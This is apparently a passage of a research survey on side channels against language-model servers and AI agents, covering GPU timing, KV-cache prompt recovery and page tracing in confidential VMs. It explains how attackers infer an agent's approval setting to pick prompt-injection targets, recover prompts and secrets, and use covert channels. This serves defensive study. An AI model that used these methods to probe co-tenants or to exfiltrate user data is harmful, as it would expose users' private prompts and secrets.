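| None | 95.83% | 11,846.2 ms |

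With the 1 ms pause used in the main study, the attack made each request take about three times as long, which an operator monitoring response times should notice. Measuring less often was harder to notice, but the attack then did only somewhat better than guessing.

Knowing the exact task is probably the hardest requirement to meet with a general-purpose agent. After a few steps, the agent's prompt contains tool results and file contents that an outsider can't reproduce, and any of these can change which experts run. An agent that performs the same published workflow every night would be a more realistic target. In the experiment, the "agent" was a model that chose between two actions in a fixed format and never ran any tools. In the main measurements, it only read the task.

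There is some evidence that the underlying dependence extends to more realistic work. Fu and colleagues recorded which experts a different model, gpt-oss-120b, used while reading a tool's message in a simulated coding task. From the experts used for the last 32 tokens of that message, a classifier could tell with 98.33% accuracy whether the prompt contained a confirmation rule. The message's length alone gave 59.03%. But the classifier read the list of experts directly, so the result doesn't show that a neighbour could recover the same information by timing.

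The server software matters too. The attack used Hugging Face Transformers, which runs the experts one after another. In a test of vLLM, a widely used model server, each of 360 steps of text generation launched the same sequence of 216 GPU jobs, whichever experts the model used. A fixed sequence should leak less, although individual jobs could still vary in length. The test covered only text generation, whereas the main attack observed the model reading a task. How well PolicySniff would work against vLLM is therefore unknown. Moving the approval rule out of the prompt made the timing attack fail in a limited test.

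### Signals between MIG instances

Fu and colleagues' observer in the sibling instance saw nothing because the two instances ran in parallel rather than in turns. Other signals can still cross between instances.

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a side channel between MIG instances on Nvidia's H100. When a program launches a GPU job, the hardware issues a memory barrier, a command that keeps memory operations in the right order. MIG gives each instance its own part of the GPU's cache, but the barrier also affects the other parts. This makes one type of read in a neighbouring instance take about 0.7% longer, so an attacker who performs many such reads can tell when the neighbour launches jobs.

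From the pattern of launches, an attacker could distinguish 20 language models with an average F1 score of 94.28% and estimate how much text a model produced. A model launches long jobs at wide intervals while processing a prompt, then shorter, more frequent ones while generating text, so the attacker can see when generation starts and ends. For outputs of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, this method gave the exact token count 97.4% of the time. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim processed a fixed number of requests at once, such as one, which is more typical of a personal model than of a commercial service.

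The results on the H200 were the same, but on the A100, launching a job does not issue a barrier, and the attack failed. The sibling-instance control in the PolicySniff experiments ran on an A100 and looked only for time slices, so it doesn't establish that MIG would hide the approval setting on a newer GPU. It may not, because if a server runs each expert as separate work, the number of jobs it launches depends on how many experts the model uses, which is what revealed the setting. Neither group tested whether the memory barriers would expose the setting.

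*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack between MIG instances on another product, the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU that can read each other's memory. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads each part of the processor's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves that part to the GPU, where access is faster. The attacker repeatedly triggers these moves with its own data and times them. All MIG instances share the driver, so a move takes longer when the driver is also handling a neighbour's jobs.

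The researchers used these delays to identify language models with about 90% accuracy or better and to estimate the number of tokens a model processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They could also infer something about a tenant who ran nothing on the GPU, because changes to a program's CPU memory can also delay a move. That could matter for agents, whose tools mostly run on the CPU, but the test used standard benchmark programs.

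Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink, the connection between its chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues object that their attack doesn't require the two tenants to share that connection. Nvidia is right that nobody recovered any text this way, but whether the leak is harmless depends on what the operator wants to hide.

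The lengths of an agent's prompts and outputs over several steps could reveal a fair amount about what it is doing. If the server keeps its results for the earlier conversation, it processes only the new text at each step, so the length of that text would indicate how much the last tool call returned, such as the size of a file. A short output followed by a pause would suggest that the agent was running a tool. These are inferences from how agents call models, and none of these studies tested them.

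Covert channels are also possible under MIG. Fu and colleagues had a program in one instance alternate between computing and idling in half-second slots, while a second program in the sibling instance read the whole GPU board's power consumption. The second program decoded all 25,920 bits correctly, at about two bits per second. Gu and colleagues reached up to 1,570 bits per second with memory barriers, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached about 8,500 with the counters on the GH200.

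### Signals between separate GPUs

Renting a whole GPU avoids sharing these components, but some hardware outside the GPU is still shared. Song, Cao and colleagues showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026) that two GPUs can interfere with each other through the server's main memory. The attacker uses one GPU to repeatedly read their own data from main memory. These reads slow down when another GPU writes to many different memory locations through the same memory controller, the hardware that handles access to main memory.

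A language model causes such writes when it is too large for its GPU and keeps part of its data in main memory. The slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating, so its duration indicates output length. When the researchers set the output lengths themselves, the estimates ranked them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When the model decided where to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These figures include only the runs in which the attacker could separate one request from the next, which it did in six of nine tests on the larger models.

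The same measurement sometimes revealed whether a model had refused a request, because a refusal can be much shorter than an answer. Balanced accuracy was 95.5% in a test of one small model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it was 65% and 82% in two tests, and a third test failed. The method didn't work with Mistral-7B, which answered nearly all of the problematic requests at full length.

Many services don't meet this attack's conditions either. Requests had to be a couple of seconds apart. The attack also performed no better than chance against vLLM combined with LMCache, which can keep stored prompt results in main memory, because that system wrote to memory only in short bursts. Placing the two tenants on separate memory controllers removed the signal too, reducing the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3.

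PolicySniff's observer on another GPU could not have detected this effect because it timed only turns on its own GPU. Fu and colleagues also mention GhostAccess, a 2026 attack that identifies the architecture and size of another tenant's model through the processor's last-level cache, on systems where the processor and GPU share memory.

| Study | Where the attacker runs | What it learned | Main restriction |
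|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Same GPU | The network being trained; the website on display | Accuracy falls when other programs come and go |
| Fu and colleagues | Same GPU or same MIG instance | The agent's approval setting | The attacker must know the exact task |
| Gu and colleagues | Another MIG instance on an H100 or H200 | The model; the length of its output | The model handles a fixed number of requests at once |
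| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Another MIG instance on a GH200 | The model; the length of the prompt | Tenants use the same driver |
| Song, Cao and colleagues | Another GPU, same memory controller | The length of the output; sometimes a refusal | The model keeps writing to main memory |

### Confirming a prompt piece by piece

An ordinary customer of a model service may be able to exploit its key-value cache, which stores results from processing prompts, even without being able to run programs on the service's GPUs. The results for each token depend on that token and everything before it, so the server can reuse them only up to the first difference between two prompts.

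If the server reuses results across customers, anyone can test a guess about how another person's prompt begins by sending the guessed text and checking whether the reply starts sooner than it does for unfamiliar text.

Each test needs to settle only one token, which makes an enormous difference. Suppose a secret consists of $n$ tokens, each with $m$ possible values. Someone who has to guess all of it at once may need up to $m^n$ attempts. If each correct token can be confirmed before moving on to the next, the maximum is

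$$m + m + \dots + m = n\,m.$$

A model's software might split an API key of 32 hexadecimal digits into 16 two-digit tokens, each with 256 possible values. Guessing the whole key at once could take $256^{16}$ attempts, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, but guessing it one token at a time takes at most 4,096. The attacker would also need to know the exact text before the key, because a single wrong token there prevents any match.

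When the text is ordinary language, the attacker can use its own language model to predict likely next tokens and try those first, which takes fewer guesses than trying every possible token.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, measured the time until the first token of the reply. On a test server, they recovered standing instructions with an average accuracy of 89.0%, using about 111 requests per recovered token. They also examined semantic caches, which store complete answers and return them when a later question has a similar meaning, so an attacker doesn't need to guess the exact wording to learn that someone asked about a topic. With five attempts per question, they detected this with 95.4% accuracy.

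### Reading a prompt from the order of replies

*I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes an attack on SGLang, a model server that also uses its cache to decide which request to handle next. When several requests are waiting, SGLang first handles the one that shares the longest opening with stored text. The attacker submits several guesses among filler requests, and a correct guess moves ahead of the wrong ones. The attacker can then tell which guess was right from the order of the replies, without precise timing.

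The published success rates are 95% when the attacker knows nothing in advance, 98% when it knows the rest of the prompt and wants the template, and 99% when it knows the template and wants the user's input. These rates are averages over three collections of prompts and include partial recoveries. The attacker recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts (81%) in full without prior knowledge, and 1,318 of the 1,333 inputs (99%) in full when it knew the template.

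In one example, Wu and colleagues needed only 60 guesses to fill in the gender, age, weight and height missing from a fitness-plan template. Background knowledge also helps with unusual words, reducing the guesses needed for the first part of "Frankish" from 4,093 to 24. More than 90% of tokens needed fewer than ten guesses, but a single unpredictable one could stop the attack, because the attacker must guess each token before confirming any that follow.

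The published request counts leave out the filler requests. In the experiments that measured cost, the attacker tested one guess at a time and needed more than 30 filler requests for each, so the actual traffic was much larger. Limiting each customer's requests would therefore slow the attack considerably. A busy server is also harder to attack because it discards old results to free memory for new prompts. On one GPU, the length of the recovered text began to fall once more than about 200 simulated users were sending a combined 0.8 requests per second.

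All these experiments ran on a local server with a single GPU. A large service has many GPUs, so the attacker's guess may reach one that never processed the victim's prompt. Wu and colleagues did not test this. Song, Pang and colleagues examined commercial services and found signs of shared caches at several, including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI. They could also infer which documents another user had processed in a document-summary service that used a commercial model. They reported the problem to the developers and providers in September 2024, and providers may have separated their caches since.

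### What this means for an agent's prompt

An agent's prompt usually begins with standing instructions and descriptions of its tools, followed by the user's request. If every user of a product has the same instructions and an attacker can learn them, the request is exposed in the same way as the gaps in the fitness template. Tool results and file contents come later and are better protected, since the attacker would first have to recover everything before them. If a user name, date or folder path appears near the start of the prompt, the attacker would also have to guess it before recovering anything after it.

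An attacker could also learn an approval setting from a shared cache, far more easily than with PolicySniff. An attacker who knows the two possible instructions and the text before them could send both versions and see which one is already cached. The attack would take a handful of requests, with no program on the GPU and no noticeable slowdown. It would fail if other customers were using both versions, because both would then be in the cache. Song, Pang and colleagues have recovered unknown instructions, which is harder, but no one has published a test on an approval setting.

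### Documents in the middle of a prompt

Many agents look up documents and insert them into the prompt after private text, such as the user's profile. An attacker's guess that must match the prompt from the beginning then fails at the first private token the attacker doesn't know. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with a 300-token document. Guessing the document correctly saved 17.68 milliseconds when the attacker also knew the text before it, but only 0.06 milliseconds otherwise, too little to detect.

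Some newer systems lose this accidental protection in order to save time. LMCache, for example, can reuse stored results for a document wherever it appears in a prompt, recomputing only the parts that depend on the surrounding text. A customer can then test whether someone else has recently used a particular document by timing the reply. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, replies started after an average of 7.66 seconds when the document was cached and 8.12 seconds when it was not. Individual times varied a good deal, so a single measurement might not be enough to detect this 0.46-second difference. An agent that consulted an unusual medical guideline or a particular company's filing could reveal what its user was interested in.

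The processing time also depends on length. LMCache divides documents into chunks of 256 tokens, and for a text of $L$ tokens Sun and colleagues found approximately

$$T(L) \approx c + 38.6\left\lfloor \frac{L}{256} \right\rfloor + 0.13\,(L \bmod 256)$$

milliseconds, where $c$ is a constant. Each complete chunk adds a fixed amount, and each leftover token adds a little more. From this they estimate the length of hidden text. They describe the precision as a single token in one place and as within 30 tokens in another, and the second figure is easier to reconcile with the noise in their measurements.

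They then use the length to recover the private text before the document, working backwards from its last token. They report that the server recomputes less when the attacker correctly guesses the original token. When there were few possibilities, they report recovering up to 100% of the text, with as few as 63 requests per token. The attacker has to know which document the victim used and share a server with them. The favourable cases resemble multiple-choice questions, such as which of several diagnoses appears in a patient's profile, so they are weaker evidence about free-form text.

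### Keeping customers' caches apart

A server can make guessing harder by reusing only longer pieces of text. Song, Pang and colleagues suggest sharing results in blocks of at least $k$ tokens, which raises the maximum number of guesses from $nm$ to

$$\frac{n}{k}\,m^k.$$

For the API key made of 16 pairs, blocks of two tokens would raise the maximum number of guesses from 4,096 to about 524,000, and blocks of four would raise it to 17 billion. The researchers note that vLLM already works in blocks of 16 tokens, and that another team's more recent attack on it works only where the attacker knows the fixed structure of the prompt. Large blocks give little protection when only a few values are plausible, as with an approval setting, because the attacker can try each complete version.

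Giving each customer a separate cache is more effective. Wu and colleagues explain that vLLM identifies each stored block partly by a hash, a short code computed from the preceding tokens. If the server also includes a secret value for each customer when computing the hash, the same text from two customers gets different codes and never matches. Sun and colleagues recommend tying stored results to individual customers in this way, and say operators can configure this in systems such as vLLM and LMCache.

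If each customer has a separate cache, the server has to process a popular document again for every customer. Agents would probably lose less from this than other applications, because much of the text they repeat is their own conversation, which they send again at every step. The server can still reuse that text from the customer's own cache.

Keeping a separate cache for each account does not by itself protect users who share an account from one another. Song, Pang and colleagues point out that an application built on a commercial model generally sends all its users' requests through one developer account, so the model provider sees a single customer. One user of an agent product could therefore test guesses about another user's prompts, unless the developer and the provider also separate the users within the account.

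## Does encrypting a machine's memory hide its resource use?

A confidential virtual machine stops the cloud operator from reading a customer's memory, but not from measuring how much processor time, memory and storage the customer uses. Researchers with control of the host have recovered users' prompts from such machines without decrypting anything.

### What the encryption covers

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts memory with a key that the host's software can't obtain. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Before sending any data, a user can also request attestation, which is evidence signed by the hardware that shows which software the machine is running. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* describes the main goal of TDX as removing the need to trust the host.

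In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao write that Linux developers try to keep the contents of the machine's private memory and processor registers secret from the host. But the host keeps full control of processor time, memory and network bandwidth. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, it also creates, deletes and schedules the machines, although it must use a trusted Intel program called the TDX module to do so. An operator can't do these jobs without learning something about the customer's work.

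| What the operator does | What it can observe |
|---|---|
| Schedules the virtual processors | When each one runs and for how long, which it also needs for billing by the second |
| Supplies memory on demand | When the machine first uses a new page |
| Controls access to pages | Which 4 kB pages the machine uses, if the operator chooses to look |
| Provides the disk | Which parts of the disk the machine reads or writes, and when |
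| Carries network traffic | The size, timing and destination of packets |
| Runs its own software on the same processor | With more effort, which 64-byte pieces of memory the machine has used |

Hardware meters can also leak information. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to research in which a malicious host attacks SEV-SNP virtual machines through features that monitor and divide the cache and memory bandwidth. Another AMD notice discusses extracting encryption-key bytes through the processor's energy meter.

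The operator gets a better resource trace than a neighbour does because it can measure each virtual machine separately. Encryption does hide some detail, such as the per-command records that Zheng and colleagues proposed, which would be inside the encrypted machine. Memory totals may also become less informative. If the host supplied memory on demand, the machine would have to request new pages the first time the agent working on pydicom used 4 GB. If it kept those pages, a second burst could reuse them without another request.

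### Recording memory accesses without decrypting them

An operator who wants more detail can watch individual pages. When a virtual machine uses a page that is currently unavailable, the processor stops the machine and gives the host the page's address. The operator can turn this into a record:

1. It blocks a set of pages.
2. The virtual machine tries to use one of them and stops, and the host notes which page it was.
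3. The host unblocks that page, lets the machine continue, and blocks the page again when the machine moves on to another.

The result is an ordered list of the pages the machine used. The operator can't see the pages' contents, but it often knows which software is running and can work out which function or part of a table a page holds.

On AMD processors, the host can make pages unavailable directly. On Intel processors, only the TDX module can change the relevant tables, but it lets the host block and unblock pages for legitimate purposes, such as moving a virtual machine to another computer. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the host can use this to produce the same record.

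The researchers also found ways to tell which of a page's 64 cache lines the virtual machine had used. A host that tries to read an encrypted line gets only zeros, but the time this takes depends on the machine's activity. The read took about 350 cycles if the machine hadn't used the line. If the machine had read it, the host's read took over 150 cycles longer on one of the tested processors, because the request conflicted with the copy in the cache. A slow read therefore indicates that the machine used the line, whereas in Flush+Reload a fast read does.

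Hornetz and colleagues tested their methods on an old version of AES encryption that is disabled by default but is a standard benchmark for cache attacks. The two most reliable methods succeeded in all 1,000 runs, and the faster one took 89 milliseconds. The attack recovered only part of the first byte of the key, so it mainly shows how little noise the readings contain.

### Recovering prompts from an encrypted machine

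Their main experiment targeted the model software llama.cpp inside a TDX machine. When a prompt arrives, llama.cpp looks up the token numbers for pieces of the text in a table made up of many short lists. A fixed formula uses the piece of text to select a list, and llama.cpp goes through that list until it finds the right entry. Each lookup therefore produces a short series of memory accesses that normally ends at the entry for that piece of text.

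The attacker first had to find where the entries were. It sent the server a prompt that repeated one token about ten times, another that repeated it twice as often, and a third that repeated a different token. If the accesses to a page doubled for the second prompt and disappeared for the third, the page probably contained the first token. The attacker already knew how the entries were arranged within each page, so finding one token per page was enough. For Llama 3.2, this meant locating 2,175 pages instead of 128,256 tokens. The search took about six hours, and the results stayed valid until the server program restarted.

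After that, the attacker needed to observe each victim's prompt only once. Hornetz and colleagues measured the similarity between an original prompt $P$ and its reconstruction $P'$ as

$$1-\frac{d(P,P')}{\max(|P|,|P'|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and $|P|$ is the length of $P$. They tested 500 questions and 500 invented personal profiles.

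| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The attack's raw output includes many fragments that the software tries but that aren't in the final list of tokens. For the questions, another language model picked out the original prompt. For the profiles, the researchers counted a secret as recovered if it appeared anywhere in the raw output. This test is reasonable for a card number, which is easy to recognise, but lenient for a three-digit security code.

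The victim machine had a single virtual processor and handled one prompt at a time. The attacker knew the model's vocabulary and could send prompts of its own. Even under observation, tokenizing a question took only 62 milliseconds on average with Llama, so a user would hardly notice the delay. Hornetz and colleagues point out that a GPU with encrypted memory would not prevent the attack, because tokenization happens on the CPU. If an agent calls a remote model, this CPU belongs to the model server, so the server's operator could recover the prompt, but the operator of the agent's sandbox could not.

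### An attack that needs no test prompts

A user could rent a confidential machine to run a private model and accept no one else's prompts. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, recovered text in this situation too. They attacked software that saves time by skipping neurons (individual units of the network) that are inactive for the current token. Each neuron's relevant weights take up 6 or 8 kB, more than one memory page, so a record of the pages accessed shows which neurons the model used.

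The attacker finds these pages by watching the disk. When the machine loads the model, the host detects its request for the part of the file that contains the weights. The host can then temporarily block pages to find out where the machine puts the weights in encrypted memory.

The attacker uses its own copy of the model to recover text from the observed neuron activations. It ranks the possible next tokens by probability, calculates which neurons each one would activate, and accepts the first token that matches the observed pattern. Fifteen neurons can produce $2^{15}=32{,}768$ patterns, barely enough to distinguish a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens even in the ideal case. With 100 neurons, the reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping token sequences with a maximum of 1, for all five models tested. Observing the neurons slowed the models by only 3.7%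 to 7.2%.

The attack works only on software that skips inactive neurons and does at least part of this work on the CPU. Two of the five models don't naturally have enough inactive neurons, so the researchers changed the software to ignore the weakest half of their neurons. When they assumed that the busiest half of the neurons ran on a GPU, where the attacker couldn't observe them, recovery remained perfect for three models but almost completely failed for OPT-6.7b, with a BLEU score of 0.03.

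### Private data analysis

Data-analysis programs are also at risk, and they are closer than language models to the tools an agent might run. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) examined such programs on AMD's SEV-SNP. They measured an attack's normalized advantage, which is how much it improves on the best guess made without it. If two answers are equally likely and the attack is right with probability $p$, this advantage is $2p-1$, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

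One program was designed to count which web addresses were common among many users without revealing any individual's contribution. To learn which of two addresses a user had submitted, the operator filled the rest of the batch with 99 fake reports of the first address. If the user had submitted the second, a loop ran one extra time because the program had two different addresses to process instead of one. The operator could tell the two cases apart every time. Many of an agent's tools also do one round of work per file or test, so they could reveal how many there were in the same way.

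Identifying the address from 301 possibilities was harder. The attack's normalized advantage was 0.44, meaning it closed 44% of the gap between the best blind guess and certainty.

The researchers also tested two database designs intended to hide which record a user looks up. Page accesses alone gave an advantage of only 0.03. But on the processors they used, the host can read the encrypted data, and the same content at the same address always has the same encrypted form, so the host can see whether a value has changed. With this information, the advantage rose to 0.80 for one design and 0.32 for the other, or 90% and 66% correct answers. TDX doesn't let the host read encrypted memory. AMD says in its notice on *SNPeek* that its newer Zen 5 processors can also block such reads, though Zhang, Cheu and colleagues noted that KVM, Linux's virtualization software, did not yet support this.

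In a third experiment, a malicious query inside the confidential machine changed memory in a pattern the host could read. This covert channel carried 497,000 bits per second without errors. A malicious package that an agent installed could use such a channel to pass a user's secrets to a cooperating operator.

Detailed observation can be very slow, however. Recording one test program's page accesses increased its running time from 0.46 milliseconds to 0.56 seconds, a factor of about 1,200. An operator could hardly trace an agent's whole run this way without being noticed. Watching a few well-chosen pages, as Jo and colleagues did, would work better.

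### What the vendors promise

Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude page and cache observation from the attacks their confidential machines are supposed to withstand, according to Zhang, Cheu and colleagues. In its notice on *TDXRay*, AMD describes the techniques as already known, documented and out of scope. It advises software developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets "where appropriate". AMD takes the same position on its cache and bandwidth monitors. For the energy meter, it also offers a setting that restricts the host's access.

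Reshetova and Bilbao, by contrast, include side channels in the attack surface of a confidential Linux machine, though they don't discuss how to defend against them.

AMD's advice suits an encryption library, which has little code and a clearly defined secret, but it is much less useful for an agent. An agent runs compilers, package managers and test suites that others wrote without this problem in mind, and it chooses its next command partly based on private files. Individual components are easier to fix. Hornetz and colleagues tested a token table with uniform access patterns, and lookups took 52 to 369 times as long but still only microseconds each. *OTRO* (2026) also proposes protecting tokenization in this way.

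### Which observers remain?

None of these experiments involved an agent running tools. Forough and colleagues found that most research on confidential computing for AI concerns single model calls, so it offers little evidence about an agent's tools or long-term memory. They compared seven protective systems and judged that three partially addressed side channels and none fully did. One of the three, Omega, runs agents on SEV-SNP and checks their tool calls.

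Even without tracing pages, an operator could probably learn something about an agent from its disk reads. If the sandbox starts from a public image, the operator knows where each file is stored and can see when the agent first loads a particular compiler or test program. Jo and colleagues point out that disk encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the files in the same places. Unlike an observer timing a shared page cache, the operator would also know which customer's machine made the request.

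| Observer | What memory encryption prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Reading memory and registers | Measuring resource use; observing pages, caches, disk and network requests |
| Co-tenant | Some ways of reading another machine's memory | Timing shared caches and other contention |
| Another program in the same virtual machine | Nothing | Reading system figures; timing shared files and hardware |
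| Another customer of the model server | Nothing | Timing replies that depend on shared stored results |

Memory encryption does little to stop a co-tenant who only times their own work, because confidential machines still share processors and caches with others. It does stop the host from merging identical memory pages from different customers, because each machine has its own key. Without those merged pages, Flush+Reload lacks the shared memory it needs to work between the machines. The host's page cache may still leak information between confidential machines that start from the same disk image, unless each customer's copy has its own encryption key.

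## How much risk does a reported accuracy imply?

Two attacks with the same reported accuracy can pose very different risks, depending on how common the secret is and how closely real conditions resemble the experiment. For example, Fu and colleagues published enough detail about the PolicySniff attack on approval settings to work through its consequences. In their main test, the attacker's balanced accuracy was 94.17%.

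### From accuracy to bits

An attacker's uncertainty about a secret $S$ before observing anything is its entropy,

$$H(S)=-\sum_s P(s)\log_2 P(s).$$

The mutual information between the secret and the attacker's guess $G$ is then

$$I(S;G)=H(S)-H(S\mid G).$$

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once the guess is known. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses these definitions to measure leaks.

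If an agent is equally likely to have either of two approval settings, $H(S)$ is exactly 1 bit. Suppose the attacker is right 94.17% of the time for each setting and wrong 5.83% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9417\log_2 0.9417-0.0583\log_2 0.0583\approx 0.082+0.239=0.321,$$

so each decision yields about $1-0.321\approx 0.68$ bits.

This figure understates what the attacker gains from a single guess. The attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 94.17%, a factor of 1.88, or 0.91 bits on the same logarithmic scale. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) found in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* that mutual information typically underestimates an attacker's advantage.

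### When the secret is rare

Fu and colleagues tested both settings equally often, but an attacker may be looking for a rare one. It then needs to know the attack's precision, the share of flagged agents that really have the setting. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), a paper on recognising websites from network traffic, gives the formula as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct flags and $FP$ the number of false alarms.

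Suppose 5% of deployments let the agent act without asking, and the attacker is right 94.17% of the time about each kind. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.05\times 0.9417}{0.05\times 0.9417+0.95\times 0.0583}=\frac{0.0471}{0.0471+0.0554}\approx 46\%.$$

Out of 1,000 deployments, the attacker flags 47 of the 50 it is looking for, whose agents don't ask first, and 55 of the other 950, so more than half its flags are wrong. Someone who assumed that every agent asks first would be right 95% of the time, slightly more often than the attacker.

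The attack can still help an attacker choose targets for prompt injection. It improves the attacker's odds from one in twenty to almost one in two, and a failed attempt may have few consequences for them. But the same result would be poor evidence that any particular agent acts without asking.

The calculation assumes equal error rates for the two settings, which a balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee. An attacker that finds every permissive agent but wrongly flags 11.66% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 94.17% but a precision of only 31%. One that misses 11.66% of the permissive agents and raises no false alarms has the same balanced accuracy and a precision of 100%. A study should therefore report both error rates. Sampling error also makes the precision uncertain. If the error rates are equal, the ends of the published 95% interval, 90.42% and 97.50%, correspond to precisions of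 33% and 67%.

### Does watching for longer help?

A second observation can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. Each flag multiplies the odds that the agent has the setting by $0.9417/0.0583\approx 16.2$. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, the odds after $n$ flags in a row are

$$\frac{1}{19}\times 16.2^{\,n}.$$

One flag gives a probability of 46%, two give 93%, and three give 99.6%.

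However, repeated runs of one agent may not be independent. Random interference from other programs changes from run to run, but a task that takes unusually long under one setting will probably do so again. Agents can take different steps on each attempt, which adds some variation, but the model, instructions and repository stay the same. In the extreme case, the attacker makes the same mistake every time, and the probability stays at 46% no matter how many runs it observes. The 94.17% already includes some repetition, since the attacker averaged two requests for each decision.

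The benefit of averaging requests varied between tests in Fu and colleagues' hardware replays. The researchers replayed summaries of a model's expert use on a circuit board and tried to infer the approval setting from the board's power consumption. Averaging five requests raised accuracy from 81.67% to 100% in one set of tests, but only from 72.22% to 75% in another, which used new repositories. A majority vote among five independent observations would have reached about 87% in the second set. Each set had only six test repositories, so chance may explain some of the shortfall. For the same reason, the researchers did not count repeated runs on one repository as independent when they calculated their intervals.

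### Closed-world and open-world tests

PolicySniff's attacker chose between two settings it already knew. This is a closed-world test, in which the right answer is always on the attacker's list. In an open-world test, the attacker must also recognise when the right answer is something it has never seen. An attacker that had only learned to tell pydicom from streamlink would label every other repository as one of the two.

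Even an open-world test can favour the attacker. *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel* (2018) describes recognising websites through a processor cache. Its closed-world data consisted of 10,000 recordings of 100 websites, and its open-world test added 5,000 recordings of other sites. Two-thirds of the recordings therefore came from the 100 websites, whereas other sites would make up a far larger share of most people's browsing. A classifier that always answered "not one of the 100" would have scored 33.3%.

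*Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) proposes stating the assumed ratio explicitly. If there are $r$ visits to other sites for each visit to a listed one, precision is

$$\pi_r=\frac{TPR}{TPR+WPR+r\cdot FPR}.$$

$TPR$ is the share of visits to listed sites that the attacker identifies correctly, $WPR$ is the share of those visits it mistakes for visits to a different listed site, and $FPR$ is the share of all other visits it wrongly flags as visits to a listed site. With only one item on the list, $WPR$ is zero, and setting $r$ to 19 gives the 46% calculated above.

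In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) applied this measure to Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. They mixed recordings of visits to 103 chosen pages with real users' encrypted traffic. With ten other visits for each visit to a chosen page, the best attack had a precision of 95.6% and found 92.2% of the visits to chosen pages. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of other visits. If there were a thousand other visits for each one to a chosen page, only about one flag in five would be right, although an attacker could then set a stricter threshold and miss more visits.

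Very high precision at a low base rate is also hard to prove. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tried to detect conversations about money laundering from the size and timing of a language model's encrypted replies. For 17 of 28 models, it projected 100% precision with 10,000 background conversations for each target, while finding 5% to 20% of the targets. The dataset had only 11,716 background questions. Even if all of them had been used as test data with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 in 11,716 at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be 2.6 false alarms for every target conversation, and precision would be below 10%. The projected 100% may still be right, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

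These three studies concern network traffic or web browsing. No one has measured how often an agent's neighbour, watching its resource use, would raise false alarms among the wide range of tasks on a commercial service.

### Laboratory conditions that raise the score

Profiling the exact task removes much of the variation an attacker would otherwise face. Shadbeh and colleagues show that what an attacker learns from profiling can fail to transfer between networks. One recognition method scored an F1 of 0.964 on a standard laboratory dataset, but only 0.046 when trained on recordings from a computer in Australia and tested on recordings from Canada. Training on recordings from both places raised the score to 0.974. A method that ignored timing still scored 0.939 across the two networks, so the drop depends on which features the attacker uses. PolicySniff's attacker had reference timings for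 every task from the same GPU, which resembles the test that included both networks in training.

Researchers can also pin the attacker's and victim's programs to particular processor cores. An operating system normally moves programs between cores, which can separate the two or change how strongly they interfere. Pinning keeps them in the best position for the attack, but a cloud customer usually can't choose where someone else's program runs. Silencing other tenants also helps, because the attacker doesn't have to work out who caused each slowdown. Kim and colleagues' attack on GPU time slices, for instance, became much less accurate when the number of other programs varied.

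Such conditions are common in research on processor side channels. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, 2026) reviewed 83 attack papers from leading security and computer-architecture conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked the experiments for 19 kinds of flaw and found an average of 5.72 per paper, counting partial flaws. The totals below differ because not every criterion applied to every paper.

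| Flaw | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| No test of whether the attack withstands noise | 30 of 81 (37.0%), and partly in another 21 |
| Tests only on highly controlled or simplified systems | 14 of 83 (16.9%) |
| Tests on a single hardware platform | 17 of 82 (20.7%) |
| Number of measurements missing or incomplete | 30 of 70 (42.8%) |
| Unfair comparison with earlier attacks | 35 of 52 (67.3%) |
| No code or other materials for repeating the work | 41 of 83 (49.4%) |

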